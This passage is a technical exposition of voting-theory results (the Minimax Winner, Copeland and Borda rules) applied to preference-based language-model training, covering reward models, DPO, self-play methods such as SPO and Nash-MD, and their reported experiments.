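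Brandl and colleagues prove that the rule which returns all Minimax Winners is the only one that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. A rule here takes the share of raters who hold each complete ranking and returns one or more lotteries. The theorem also assumes that:

- if the rule returns two lotteries, it returns every mixture of them;
- the rule is upper hemi-continuous in the shares of raters;
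- with one rater and two options, it chooses the option the rater prefers;
- it is decisive, meaning that any population for which it returns several lotteries has others arbitrarily close to it for which it returns just one;
- there are infinitely many possible options, though each choice involves only finitely many.

They also prove that, under the same assumptions, no non-probabilistic rule satisfies both conditions. Such a rule selects a set of options and accepts every lottery over that set.

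The second theorem doesn't cover the Copeland rule because the rule isn't decisive. If three options form a cycle with clear margins, small changes in the population leave the cycle intact and all three remain winners. Copeland's failures therefore need separate examples. Some indecisive rules satisfy both conditions, such as the Pareto rule, which returns every option except those that all raters rank below the same other option.

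If only one of the two conditions is required, other rules also qualify. Random dictatorship and the Borda rule are population-consistent but not composition-consistent. Replacing each margin with its cube gives a lottery that is composition-consistent but not population-consistent, because the cube of an average isn't the average of the cubes.

### Why the two conditions leave only one rule

With two options, the conditions force majority rule. Suppose instead that a rule gave each option a probability equal to its share of the raters, and that 60% of raters rank three responses abc while 40% rank them cba. Options a and b are next to each other in both rankings, and so are b and c, so there are two components to choose from:

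- If we treat a and b as the component, it gets 60% against c, and a gets 60% of that, which is 36%.
- If we treat b and c as the component, a faces it alone and gets 60%.

The rule can't give a both 36% and 60%. Choosing a every time avoids the contradiction.

The same argument works for any probability λ strictly between 0 and 1. If a rule chooses a over b with probability λ, it must also allow λ², λ⁴ and so on. By continuity and mixing, it must then allow every lottery over a and b. Decisiveness permits this at an exact tie, but population-consistency would extend it to a whole range of majorities, which decisiveness rules out. So whenever there is a majority, the rule must choose one option with certainty, and the assumption about a single rater ensures that it's the majority's option.

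With more options, Brandl and colleagues first suppose that the rule returns a lottery that loses to an option x. They then split each option into a number of clones proportional to its probability. For example, a lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 becomes one that draws each of six clones with probability 1/6. This step is why the theorem needs an unlimited supply of options.

They then average over relabellings of the clones and mix in raters spread evenly over all possible rankings, until x beats every other option by a small margin. By population-consistency, the rule still returns a lottery that spreads its probability evenly over several options. But they also show that the rule must return a Condorcet winner when the rankings are close to evenly spread, so it must return x as well. The rule would then return both the lottery and x across a whole region of populations, which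 contradicts decisiveness. So the rule can return only Minimax Winners, and by continuity it must return all of them.

### From shares to a finite panel

The original theorem describes a population by the share of raters with each ranking, so it ignores the number of raters. Brandl and Brandt prove it for a finite number of raters, as in most other results in social choice theory and all real panels. They must separately assume homogeneity, which means that duplicating the entire electorate changes nothing. The original theorem didn't need this assumption because duplication leaves the shares the same.

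They also replace decisiveness with resolvability, which requires that whenever a rule returns several lotteries, adding some single voter would leave just one. The Minimax Winner passes, because adding any voter to an even electorate makes it odd, and the lottery is then unique. The Copeland rule fails in the group of six above, where every win is by two votes. A seventh rater can't reverse or tie any of them, so all three options remain winners.

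The other assumptions become weaker. With one voter and two options, the rule only has to avoid returning the worse option as its sole result. A milder form of continuity is enough, and probabilities no longer have to be rational. The negative theorem becomes stronger, since non-probabilistic rules can't satisfy even population-consistency and cloning-consistency together.

Brandl and Brandt also test which of the theorem's assumptions are necessary. Without resolvability, for example, a rule that always returns every lottery would satisfy the remaining assumptions. They leave open whether the theorem needs homogeneity.

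The theorem requires an infinite supply of options in this setting. If the number of possible options is finite and at least five, some rule satisfies all the other conditions but occasionally returns lotteries that aren't Minimax Winners. According to the paper, every lottery returned by a rule for finite sets is still at least approximately a Minimax Winner. A developer with a fixed list of responses can therefore rely on the exact theorem only if the rule would also have to handle responses that aren't on the list.

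### Should a developer accept the conditions?

A developer still has to decide whether to accept the theorem's conditions. Someone who wants a 60% majority to get 60% of the draws has to reject composition-consistency, as the example with abc and cba shows. They can keep cloning-consistency, which random dictatorship satisfies. Brandl and colleagues prove that population-consistency and cloning-consistency also single out the Minimax Winner if the rule must accept Condorcet winners, but a supporter of proportional lotteries rejects the Condorcet requirement too.

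A supporter of the Copeland rule can question population-consistency. In the nine-rater example, a beats both rivals when everyone votes together, so it's hard to see why the merged group should have to keep b. The six raters' three-way tie obscured a's position in the smaller group, where it was only narrowly behind b and well ahead of c.

A drawback of ignoring copies is that the rule discards how often a model gives each answer. If a model gives the same answer in 60 of 100 samples, that frequency may be a sign that the answer is correct. But it is evidence about the model, not about what raters prefer, and a developer who trusts it can use it separately.

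### Comparisons without complete rankings

Raters of language models compare pairs and rarely rank a whole list. Developers often use a fitted model to estimate the missing comparisons. The Minimax Winner keeps both properties on any table of margins, as Brandt points out, because the two proofs above never use rankings.

The uniqueness result also carries over if a rule depends only on the margins and satisfies the conditions for every table. Brandt's three-option example has margins of 1, 1/3 and 2/3, which no group of consistent rankers could produce. Merging it with an equally large group that is evenly split on every pair halves the margins to 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Twelve raters can produce these margins if four rank the options abc, three bca and five cab.

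By the theorem, the rule must choose probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for those twelve. The evenly split group accepts every lottery, so any lottery the rule chose for the original table must also be chosen after the merger. The rule must therefore choose the same lottery for the original table. The argument works for any table, because shrinking the margins far enough always gives a table that consistent rankers can produce.

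The merging proof assumes that each group has the same weight in every pair, which may not hold when a developer estimates the margins from real data. Suppose two groups have the same cycle, a over b over c over a, with margins of 0.3 in one and 0.1 in the other. Each group's lottery gives every option a probability of 1/3. If all the comparisons of a with b come from the first group and the other comparisons come equally from both, the pooled margins are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the lottery changes to 2/7 for a, 2/7 for b and 3/7 for c. Weighting the comparisons so that each group counts equally in every pair would restore the original lottery.

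Copies can distort a fitted model in a similar way. *Evaluating Agents* gives an example with Elo, the chess rating system, which fits one score to each player. Agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, the fitted scores predict that A beats C only about 63% of the time. With a single B, the same kind of fit would predict about 78%. A rule that is immune to copies can't undo this, because the copies have already changed the margins it uses.

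## Which response does a trained reward model favour instead?

The standard method for training language models on human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains a policy to score highly on it. The developer doesn't explicitly choose between the Copeland winner and the Minimax Winner, but the fitted scores still decide which response comes first when raters disagree, so the procedure acts as a voting rule. Swamy and colleagues liken it to computing Copeland winners. The comparison fits their definition of the Copeland winner, which sums margins, better than the definition that counts wins, as the fitting equations show.

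### From comparisons to a policy

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on example answers. That model then produces pairs of responses to each prompt, raters pick the better one, and the developer fits a reward model r to their choices. The Bradley–Terry model converts scores into win probabilities:

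Pr(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

The model's probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, and fitting minimises the average loss.

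In the third stage, the developer trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the model from the first stage. If the penalty has weight τ, the best policy is

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ)

The policy nearly always produces the response with the highest score when τ is small, and stays close to the reference policy when τ is large.

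### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Suppose raters compare every pair equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score. If we raise r(x) slightly, the loss on the comparisons between x and y changes at a rate equal to the predicted probability that x wins minus the share of raters who pick x. At the best fit, these differences cancel over all of x's opponents. In terms of margins, every option x satisfies

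Σ P(x,y) = Σ P_r(x,y), summed over all options y

where P_r(x,y) is the margin that the scores predict. The fit therefore reproduces each option's total margin, though not necessarily any single margin.

The right-hand side is larger for options with higher scores, because when r(x) is higher than r(z), the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a bigger margin for x than for z against every shared opponent. The scores therefore rank the options by their sum of margins, which is the Borda order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* credits this result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024).

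An option that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because raising its score always lowers the loss. A small penalty on squared scores makes the best score finite. It doesn't change the order of the options, because the term it adds to the right-hand side also grows with r(x).

In the earlier example with 20 raters, x beats both y and z, but y has the largest sum of margins. With z's score set to 0, the best fit gives x a score of 0.80 and y 1.16.

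| | Share of raters | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 55% | 41.1% |
| x over z | 55% | 68.9% |
| y over z | 90% | 76.1% |

The two win rates for y add up to 135% in both columns, as the fitting equation requires. But the model predicts that y beats x, when 55% of raters prefer x. A policy trained without a penalty would always send y.

Swamy and colleagues' comparison with the Copeland winner fails here if we count wins. The two rules would agree if all the margins were equal.

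*Jackpot!* tested this on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. In one population, two people in five ranked three colours red, green, blue, and the other three ranked them blue, red, green. A majority put blue first, but red has more Borda points, 7 to 6. The reward-trained policy answered red with a probability close to 1. When the researchers removed green, the same method produced a policy that nearly always answered blue. In a three-way cycle, where the Borda scores tie, the policy answered green, although the preferences did not favour it over the other colours.

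The paper presents the lottery as a way to remove this sensitivity to a third option. The lottery worked in that test because blue was a Condorcet winner. But removing one option from a three-way cycle changes the lottery too. Each option starts with a probability of 1/3, and after the removal, the preferred option of the remaining two is chosen with certainty.

The penalty makes these outcomes less extreme. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the policy in the 20-rater example sends y 49.7% of the time, x 34.7% and z 15.6%. At τ = 0.1, it sends y 97.4% of the time. A tiny difference in scores can lead to an entirely different best policy, as Swamy and colleagues warn, but only when the penalty is weak or absent.

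Xiao and colleagues see a benefit in spreading probability across responses. If 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, a policy trained with a uniform reference and τ = 1 gives that response 60% of the time. They propose requiring this match, which they call preference matching, whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly.

### When raters see some pairs more often

Pairs that raters compare more often count for more in the fitting equation, so the reward model's ranking can change even if the raters' preferences don't. In the 20-rater example, x overtakes y if raters compare x with y more than 3.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, or if they compare y with z less than a sixth as often as each of the other pairs.

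In the three-rater cycle, how often each pair is compared can alone decide the order. If all pairs are compared equally often, a, b and c get the same score. If raters compare a with b twice as often as the other pairs, a's win over b counts double and a gets the highest score. Doubling the comparisons of b with c instead would put b first.

Sampling can change the scores only within limits. A Condorcet winner never gets the lowest score. If it did, none of its predicted margins would be positive, so they couldn't balance its actual wins over the other options. For the same reason, an option that loses to all the others never gets the highest score.

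In practice, the pairs usually come from a language model. If it draws both responses independently and sends x with probability μ(x), raters compare x with y in proportion to μ(x)μ(y). The factor μ(x) appears in every term of x's fitting equation and cancels, so the scores rank responses by

Σ μ(y) P(x,y), summed over all responses y

This is the expected margin against the model that produced the data. By the earlier calculation for the 20 raters, y comes first if that model produces z more than 1/8 of the time, and x comes first if it produces z less often. If the model writes many bad answers, the response that is best at beating them can therefore look like the best one overall.

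If the penalty is weak, training makes z rare, which removes the reason for preferring y. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the trained policy almost never sends z, so x would come first if the developer collected new comparisons from that policy and refitted the scores. At τ = 1, the policy still sends z 15.6% of the time, so y would stay first. Swamy and colleagues suggest that refitting often enough on fresh comparisons may find Minimax Winners on average.

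### Can a reward model lead to the lottery?

Reward-based training misses the Minimax Winner for some combinations of preferences and reference policy (Theorem 2.4 in Swamy and colleagues' paper). The same is true of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Instead of training a separate reward model, DPO uses τ × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of response y and fits the policy directly to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

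The proof sketch uses three options whose only Minimax Winner has probabilities (x, x, 1 − 2x), with x between 1/3 and 1/2, so two options are equally likely and the third is less likely but still possible. According to the sketch, training without a penalty can favour one option, split evenly between two or treat all three alike, and none of these outcomes matches the Minimax Winner.

The full proof in the appendix allows for the penalty and uses a uniform reference policy. It uses the earlier cycle in which a beats b by 2/5, b beats c by 1 and c beats a by 1. The Minimax Winner gives a and b probability 5/12 each and c probability 1/6. The paper calls b the "unique Copeland winner", but each option wins once, so b differs only in having the largest sum of margins.

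The proof then assumes scores of 0, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, so the trained policy would produce a and c equally often, unlike the Minimax Winner. But Bradley–Terry would fit different scores. The margins of a, b and c sum to −0.6, 0.6 and 0 respectively, and with equal sampling the best fit is about −0.42, 0.42 and 0.

The conclusion still holds after the correction. With a uniform reference, the policy produces b most often, then c, then a, for any value of τ. The Minimax Winner, by contrast, chooses a and b equally often.

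| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Winner | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| Reward-trained policy, τ = 1 | 20.7% | 47.8% | 31.5% |
| Reward-trained policy, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A rival policy that always gave response b would win 61.6% of comparisons against the policy with τ = 1. Against the policy without a penalty, a rival that always gave response a would win 70%.

The appendix describes the policy DPO would pick as difficult to analyse, and instead shows that a uniform policy always has a lower loss than the Minimax Winner, so DPO does not pick the Minimax Winner. But if the policy can take any probabilities, the fitting equations require DPO's scores to equal the Bradley–Terry scores up to a constant, so at τ = 1 DPO picks the same policy as in the table.

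The margins in this example add up to 2.4 around the cycle, which is more than raters with consistent rankings could produce, but the result doesn't depend on that. Suppose 24 raters rank the three responses, with seven raters choosing the order abc, ten choosing bca and seven choosing cab. The margins are then 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12, in the same proportions as before. The Minimax Winner is unchanged, and b still has the highest score and a still has the lowest.

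Whether training produces the Minimax Winner depends on the reference policy. Training on the original margins with τ = 1 would produce it if the reference policy sent a, b and c with probabilities of about 58.9%, 25.6% and 15.5%. That would be a coincidence, since the method has no step for finding such a reference. The theorem shows only that reward-based training can fail to produce the Minimax Winner.

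### When does training select a Condorcet winner?

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences exactly, the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score beats all the others, and the trained reward model also scores it highest. Xiao and colleagues look for a condition that also covers preferences that the model doesn't describe exactly. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt, because a second label would double the cost. Every recorded margin is then 1 or −1, and a response's margins add up to its wins minus its losses. If one response wins all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest score.

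They offer this as an explanation for the method's success in practice. But the theorem concerns the recorded labels, and a response that wins all of those may not be the one that most people prefer. Take the 20 raters again, and compare two ways of collecting one label per pair:

| Recorded result | A new random rater for each pair | One random rater ranks all three |
|---|---|---|
| x beats both | 30.25% | 55% |
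| y beats both | 40.5% | 35% |
| z beats both | 4.5% | 10% |
| Cycle | 24.75% | 0% |

If a new rater judges each pair, the trained reward model favours y more often than x, even though x is the population's Condorcet winner. The model favours the rater's first choice if one person judges all three pairs. This second case may be closer to real data collection. Xiao and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in which each labeller received four to nine responses to rank.

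Reward models also share parameters across prompts, which weakens the explanation further. If thousands of similar prompts each have one label comparing an answer like x with an answer like y, those labels act partly as repeated votes on the same comparison. Their average approaches the share of raters who prefer x, so the model again ranks the answers in Borda order.

Xiao and colleagues suggest a remedy, which they call Copeland RLHF, for developers who have several labels per pair. They replace each pair's labels with a single majority verdict before fitting the usual loss. If no pair is tied, every margin in the fitting equation becomes 1 or −1, so the scores rank responses by the number of opponents they beat, and x comes first.

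The majority verdicts have to be right, which takes many raters when a contest is close. If 55% of people prefer x to y, the majority among five random raters favours x only 59% of the time, and the majority among 101 about 84%. Tied pairs are also a problem because the loss leaves them out, which has the same effect as uneven sampling.

### When the model can't give every response its own score

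The results so far let each response have any score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward models that score each response by a weighted sum of its features. This resembles training only the final layer of a language model and keeping its internal features fixed.

With this restriction, training can violate even Pareto optimality, which requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. Suppose responses a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and 60% of raters rank them abc while 40% rank them cba. The best-fitting weights are about 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

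Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, and every rater prefers it to c. If the copies are close enough to the originals, they barely change the weights, which are determined by the comparisons among a, b and c. The copy of c therefore still scores below c, even though every rater prefers it.

Ge and colleagues prove that the failure occurs for a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss used with Bradley–Terry, so changing the loss doesn't necessarily help. The fitted model can also fail to produce a complete ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when some set of weights would produce it. If scores are unrestricted, all pairs are sampled equally and raters have consistent rankings, the model preserves unanimous preferences. A response that everyone prefers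 to another does at least as well against each third response, so its sum of margins is larger.

Fitting to majority verdicts restores the majority's ranking where the features allow it, but no rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality in this setting. Ge and colleagues therefore use some additional information in a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

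1. List the rankings that some set of weights can produce, and discard any that contradict a unanimous preference.
2. Give first place to the response with the most pairwise wins among those that can still come first.
3. Fill second place in the same way, given the first, and continue down the list.

Each step requires only small linear programs. The rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks a response first if most raters do. If some weights can reproduce a ranking that agrees with every majority, the rule reproduces that ranking too. The paper offers theoretical guarantees and does not claim better performance in practice.

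The rule needs only the majority preference for each pair and which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both by sampling. Unanimity seems harder to estimate, since one dissenter among a thousand raters rules it out.

The features limit which responses any rule of this kind can choose. Suppose three equal groups have different favourites, a, b and c, and all rank a compromise m second. Then m beats each of the others by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. But if m's features are the average of those of a, b and c, its score is always the average of their scores, and no set of weights can put it alone in first place. The Copeland-based rule therefore has to pick another response.

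### A smooth loss for the Copeland rule

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, try to build the Copeland rule into the loss itself, so that ordinary gradient-based training can use individual labels. If Δ is the difference in score between the response the rater picked and the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is

−s(Δ) + (λ/2) × Δ²

The function s rises from a negative limit to a positive limit of the same size and flattens out at both ends. Widening an already large gap therefore gains very little, much as a larger majority earns no extra points under the Copeland rule. The second term keeps the scores finite.

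An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, minimising the expected loss gives the higher score to the response that most raters prefer. The logistic loss does the same. They also show that, for a fixed reward model, a smoothed count of wins approaches an exact count as s becomes a sharp step. These wins are based on the model's scores, not the raters' choices. Neither result shows that fitting three or more responses together gives the Copeland order.

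The new loss need not rank a Copeland winner first. Suppose there are four responses, where a beats b and c, b beats c, and d beats a, each by a margin of 0.5, while b and c both beat d by 0.02. The Copeland winners are a and b, with two wins each, and d has only one. If raters compare every pair equally often and λ is small enough, the new loss still ranks d first, because the ranking d, a, b, c contradicts only the two narrow results. Any ranking with another response first contradicts at least one result with a margin of 0.5.

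The size of the margins still matters because a pair that raters agree on contributes more labels in one direction. With a weak penalty, the loss in this case behaves like the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the raters on as many comparisons as possible. An and colleagues propose a separate loss for the Kemeny rule, which has a similar flattened shape. Fitting the ordinary logistic loss to majority verdicts on the same four responses gives a and b the joint highest score.

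## How is the Minimax Winner computed, and what have experiments found?

Reward-based training reaches the Minimax Winner only by coincidence, so researchers have developed methods that aim for it directly. When there are only a few responses, ordinary software can compute the exact probability that the Minimax Winner assigns to each. A language model has too many possible policies to list, so it has to approach the Minimax Winner gradually by playing against itself.

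### Solving a short list exactly

Suppose a developer has a list of responses to one prompt and knows the margin for every pair. The Minimax Winner is the solution to a linear programme. Choose the probabilities w(x) and a number v to make v as large as possible, subject to:

- Σ w(x) P(x,y) ≥ v for every option y, summed over all options x
- Σ w(x) = 1, with no w(x) below zero

The number v is the lottery's worst margin. Its maximum is always zero, so any other answer means the table contains a mistake, such as a pair whose two margins don't add up to zero.

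*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses this programme to choose among a language model's responses without retraining the model. Its method, Best-of-Nash, samples N responses to a prompt and solves for the lottery over them. The margins come from a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates how likely a random rater is to prefer the first. The preference model has to make 2,016 comparisons per prompt with 64 responses, and would have to make 499,500 with 1,000.

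The sampled list may leave out a response that would beat the lottery. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, no rival can beat the lottery by more than 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C equals 1 divided by the probability of the language model's rarest response. With 100 equally likely responses, C is 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/300. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 0.3 and the theorem requires about 3,000 samples. Real language models can produce far more than 100 responses, so the theorem guarantees little for them. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method with the same information can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

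### Two learners without regret

When there are too many options to list, a learner can improve its lottery over many rounds. In each round it chooses a lottery, then finds out how each option would have done against the opponent's lottery. Its regret is the total margin the best single option would have earned, minus the total the learner earned. If always sending option a would have earned 12 over 100 rounds and the learner earned 9, its regret is 3, or 0.03 per round.

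A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. Let Reg(T) be the most regret it can have after T rounds. Suppose two such learners play each other, choosing lotteries w₁, w₂, … and u₁, u₂, …. Then

max over w of Σ P(w,uₜ) − Σ P(wₜ,uₜ) ≤ Reg(T)

max over u of Σ P(u,wₜ) − Σ P(uₜ,wₜ) ≤ Reg(T)

Now add the two lines. Whatever one learner earns the other loses, so the second sums cancel. Dividing by T turns the remaining sums into margins against the average lotteries, w̄ and ū:

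max over w of P(w,ū) + max over u of P(u,w̄) ≤ 2Reg(T)/T

Neither maximum can be negative, because the rival can be the same lottery as the one it faces, which gives a margin of zero. So no rival beats either average lottery by more than 2Reg(T)/T, and both averages approach a Minimax Winner as T grows.

### Why one learner is enough

Training two large models against each other takes a lot of memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that the second learner is unnecessary. If both learners start with the same lottery and use the same algorithm, each option earns the same margin for both, because P(x,y) = −P(y,x). They therefore make the same update, and their lotteries stay identical in every round. If the algorithm involves chance, the learners can share random draws. A single learner playing against its own current lottery thus produces the same sequence of lotteries, and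 the average of these lotteries is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate Minimax Winner.

A more direct argument starts from the fact that a lottery always ties with itself, so a learner in self-play earns zero in every round. Its regret is then T times the margin by which the best rival beats its average lottery, so that margin is at most Reg(T)/T. The paper's bound is twice as large because it adds the two players' possible gains.

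Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, raises the probability of options that do well against the current lottery:

wₜ₊₁(x) proportional to wₜ(x) × exp(η P(x,wₜ))

The step size η controls how fast the lottery changes. Using win probabilities instead of margins gives the same rule with a different η. With three options, Swamy and colleagues' bound on Hedge's regret guarantees that after about 176,000 rounds, no rival beats the average by more than 0.01. With 1,000 options, the same guarantee requires about 1.1 million rounds, so the number of rounds grows much more slowly than the number of options.

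### The average settles but the latest lottery may not

Take the three-rater cycle, where the Minimax Winner draws each response with probability 1/3. Suppose the learner starts by drawing a 60% of the time and b and c 20% each, with η = 3. Response c beats a, so it earns the highest margin, 0.133, and the update multiplies its probability by 1.49. It multiplies b's by 0.67 and leaves a's alone. After rescaling, the new lottery is 58% a, 13% b and 29% c. Repeating the update gives:

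| Round | Latest lottery (a, b, c) | Best rival's margin against it | Average so far (a, b, c) | Best rival's margin against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.133 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.133 |
| 4 | 32%, 8%, 60% | 0.094 | 49%, 13%, 38% | 0.122 |
| 8 | 3%, 51%, 46% | 0.141 | 29%, 20%, 51% | 0.073 |
| 11 | 9%, 86%, 5% | 0.268 | 23%, 36%, 41% | 0.061 |
| 14 | 61%, 38%, 1% | 0.123 | 26%, 41%, 32% | 0.029 |

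The latest lottery shifts from mostly a to mostly c, then mostly b, and back to a. The average lottery gets harder to beat, while the latest one moves further from equal probabilities.

The drift happens at any fixed step size. In this cycle, the three options' margins against any lottery add up to zero, so multiplying by the exponential factors leaves the product of the three probabilities unchanged. But the new probabilities add up to more than 1, because the average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, which here is exp(0) = 1. Rescaling them lowers the product, which is highest when all three are equal, and so moves the lottery further from equal probabilities. Over the 14 rounds, the product falls from 0.024 to 0.002. To guarantee that the average's worst margin approaches zero, the learner must use a smaller η for longer runs.

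With large models, using the average may mean storing many past policies, because averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't generally average their behaviour. The practical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns whichever single policy does best on validation data, so the theorem about averages doesn't cover it.

One remedy is an optimistic update, which uses the latest margins to predict the next ones. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that with such an update, the latest policy approaches an exact Minimax Winner exponentially fast after an initial phase. Their result requires a Minimax Winner that gives every option a positive probability. The three-rater cycle meets this condition, but it fails if any option loses to all the others, so it would be a strong assumption for hundreds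 of responses.

### A clear winner speeds up learning

The drift also disappears if one option beats each of the others by more than Δ and their margins against each other are no larger than Δ, as Swamy and colleagues assume. The other options then lose probability exponentially fast, so the latest lottery converges as well as the average. With n options, the average is an approximate Minimax Winner with an error of at most

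(1 + 2n ln T) / (ΔT)

This bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, whereas the general bound shrinks as 1/√T. With three options, Δ = 0.2 and 100,000 rounds, it is 0.0035, compared with 0.027 for the general bound. But it grows in proportion to the number of options. With 1,000 options it is 1.15, compared with 0.066 for the general bound, so the faster rate helps only with few options or very long training.

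### The 2024 experiments with simulated agents

Swamy and colleagues call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPO. For a task with many steps, the agent compares each new attempt with a queue of its recent ones. The attempt's average margin against the queue becomes its reward, which SPO spreads evenly over the steps and passes to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers compared SPO with an agent that fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model and kept updating it during training. All the preferences came from formulas rather than people.

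The first test had three options and three groups of simulated raters whose combined preferences formed a cycle, so the exact Minimax Winner was known. Over 50 million steps, SPO's average choices nearly matched it for a range of group sizes. The reward-based agent usually settled on one option. The researchers had tried updating its reward model more often, which in theory might have brought it closer to the Minimax Winner, but training became unstable.

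Each group in this test had a preference about only one pair of options. By the formula for a cycle of three, the Minimax Winner is a lottery that draws each option with a probability equal to the size of the group that has no preference about it. If one group grows, the lottery more often draws the option that group doesn't care about. The test shows that SPO can find the lottery, but not that the lottery gives each group its share.

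The second test used a simulated four-legged robot, the MuJoCo "ant", on a flat surface. One attempt beat another if its end point was up to 45 degrees further round the circle, and the preferences also favoured ending further from the centre, up to a radius of 10. No direction could be best, so by symmetry a Minimax Winner should choose all directions equally often. During training, the ant's end point moved round in full circles, so it covered the directions on average. At any moment, though, it favoured one part of the circle, just as the latest lottery did in the three-response example.

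The ant result is weaker evidence for the theorem because the exact lottery was too hard to compute, so the researchers could only check the general pattern. The code in the appendix also gives both attempts full marks for distance when both pass the radius of 10, which breaks the rule that one side's gain is the other's loss.

Three further tests used standard control tasks, with results averaged over ten runs:

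| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| The attempt with the higher true reward wins | SPO learned as fast as the reward-based agent or faster |
| The same, with some preferences flipped at random | SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others |
| High reward overall, but with a cap on reward in the last quarter | SPO consistently changed its behaviour late in the task, while the reward-based agent often struggled to |

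The first result is the most surprising, because a true reward existed for the reward model to learn. SPO also used fewer comparisons in that test, 1 million against 2.5 million, although the researchers hadn't tried to minimise either number. When comparisons are randomly flipped, a reward model has an advantage because it averages out the noise over many of them. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might also average out the noise for SPO.

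The experiments didn't include language models. A queue of recent attempts doesn't work for them because responses to different prompts can't sensibly be compared. The learner has to sample at least two responses to each prompt instead.

### Keeping close to a reference policy

Methods for language models often change the game. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, partly because a preference model is more reliable on responses like those in its training data. Each player's payoff is its win probability minus τ times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from μ, plus τ times the opponent's divergence from μ. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

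This game always has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) proportional to μ(y) × exp(Pr(y beats π)/τ)

The formula resembles the one for a reward-trained policy, except that a response's score is its win rate against the policy itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

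The regularised solution can differ a lot from the Minimax Winner. Suppose 51% of raters prefer a to b, and the reference policy μ gives each a probability of 1/2. The Minimax Winner always chooses a. The regularised policy chooses a 52.5% of the time if τ is 0.1, and 73.1% if τ is 0.01. Regularisation weakens the objection that a bare majority gets its way every time, but it does this by keeping the policy near μ, not by measuring the share of raters who prefer each option.

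The penalty also weakens the guarantee. A rival can win with probability at most 1/2 plus τ times its own distance from μ. If τ is 0.01 and the rival always sends a response that has probability 1 in 1,000 under μ, it can win at most 56.9% of the time. A response of several hundred words may have a probability below e⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound is then above 1 and no longer limits the rival, so the guarantee is useful mainly against policies close to μ.

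In return, the latest policy can converge. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, in which the learner plays against a blend of its current policy and the reference. They prove that after T rounds the latest policy's KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. This bound shrinks more slowly when the penalty is weaker: getting the divergence below 0.01 takes up to 80,000 rounds if τ is 0.1 and up to 8 million if τ is 0.01. These figures assume that the policy can take any probabilities, which a neural network may not be able to do.

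### From one opponent to fourteen policies

Munos and colleagues tested versions of their method, which aimed at the regularised equilibrium, on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries. Unusually, the researchers compared all 14 policies with one another. The results for five of them show why comparing every pair matters. Each cell gives the row policy's win rate against the column policy.

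| | Initial model | Reward-trained | Self-play | Nash-MD | Fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 50% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Reward-trained | 99.0% | 50% | 51.1% | 40.2% | 85.2% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50% | 40.8% | 78.9% |
| Nash-MD | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% | 50% | 83.7% |
| Fixed opponent | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% | 16.3% | 50% |

The Nash-MD policy shown here, which was trained against a blend close to the current policy, beat all 13 others. This made it the Condorcet winner among the 14, and therefore both the Copeland winner and the Minimax Winner. Its narrowest win was 53.0%, over another version of Nash-MD.

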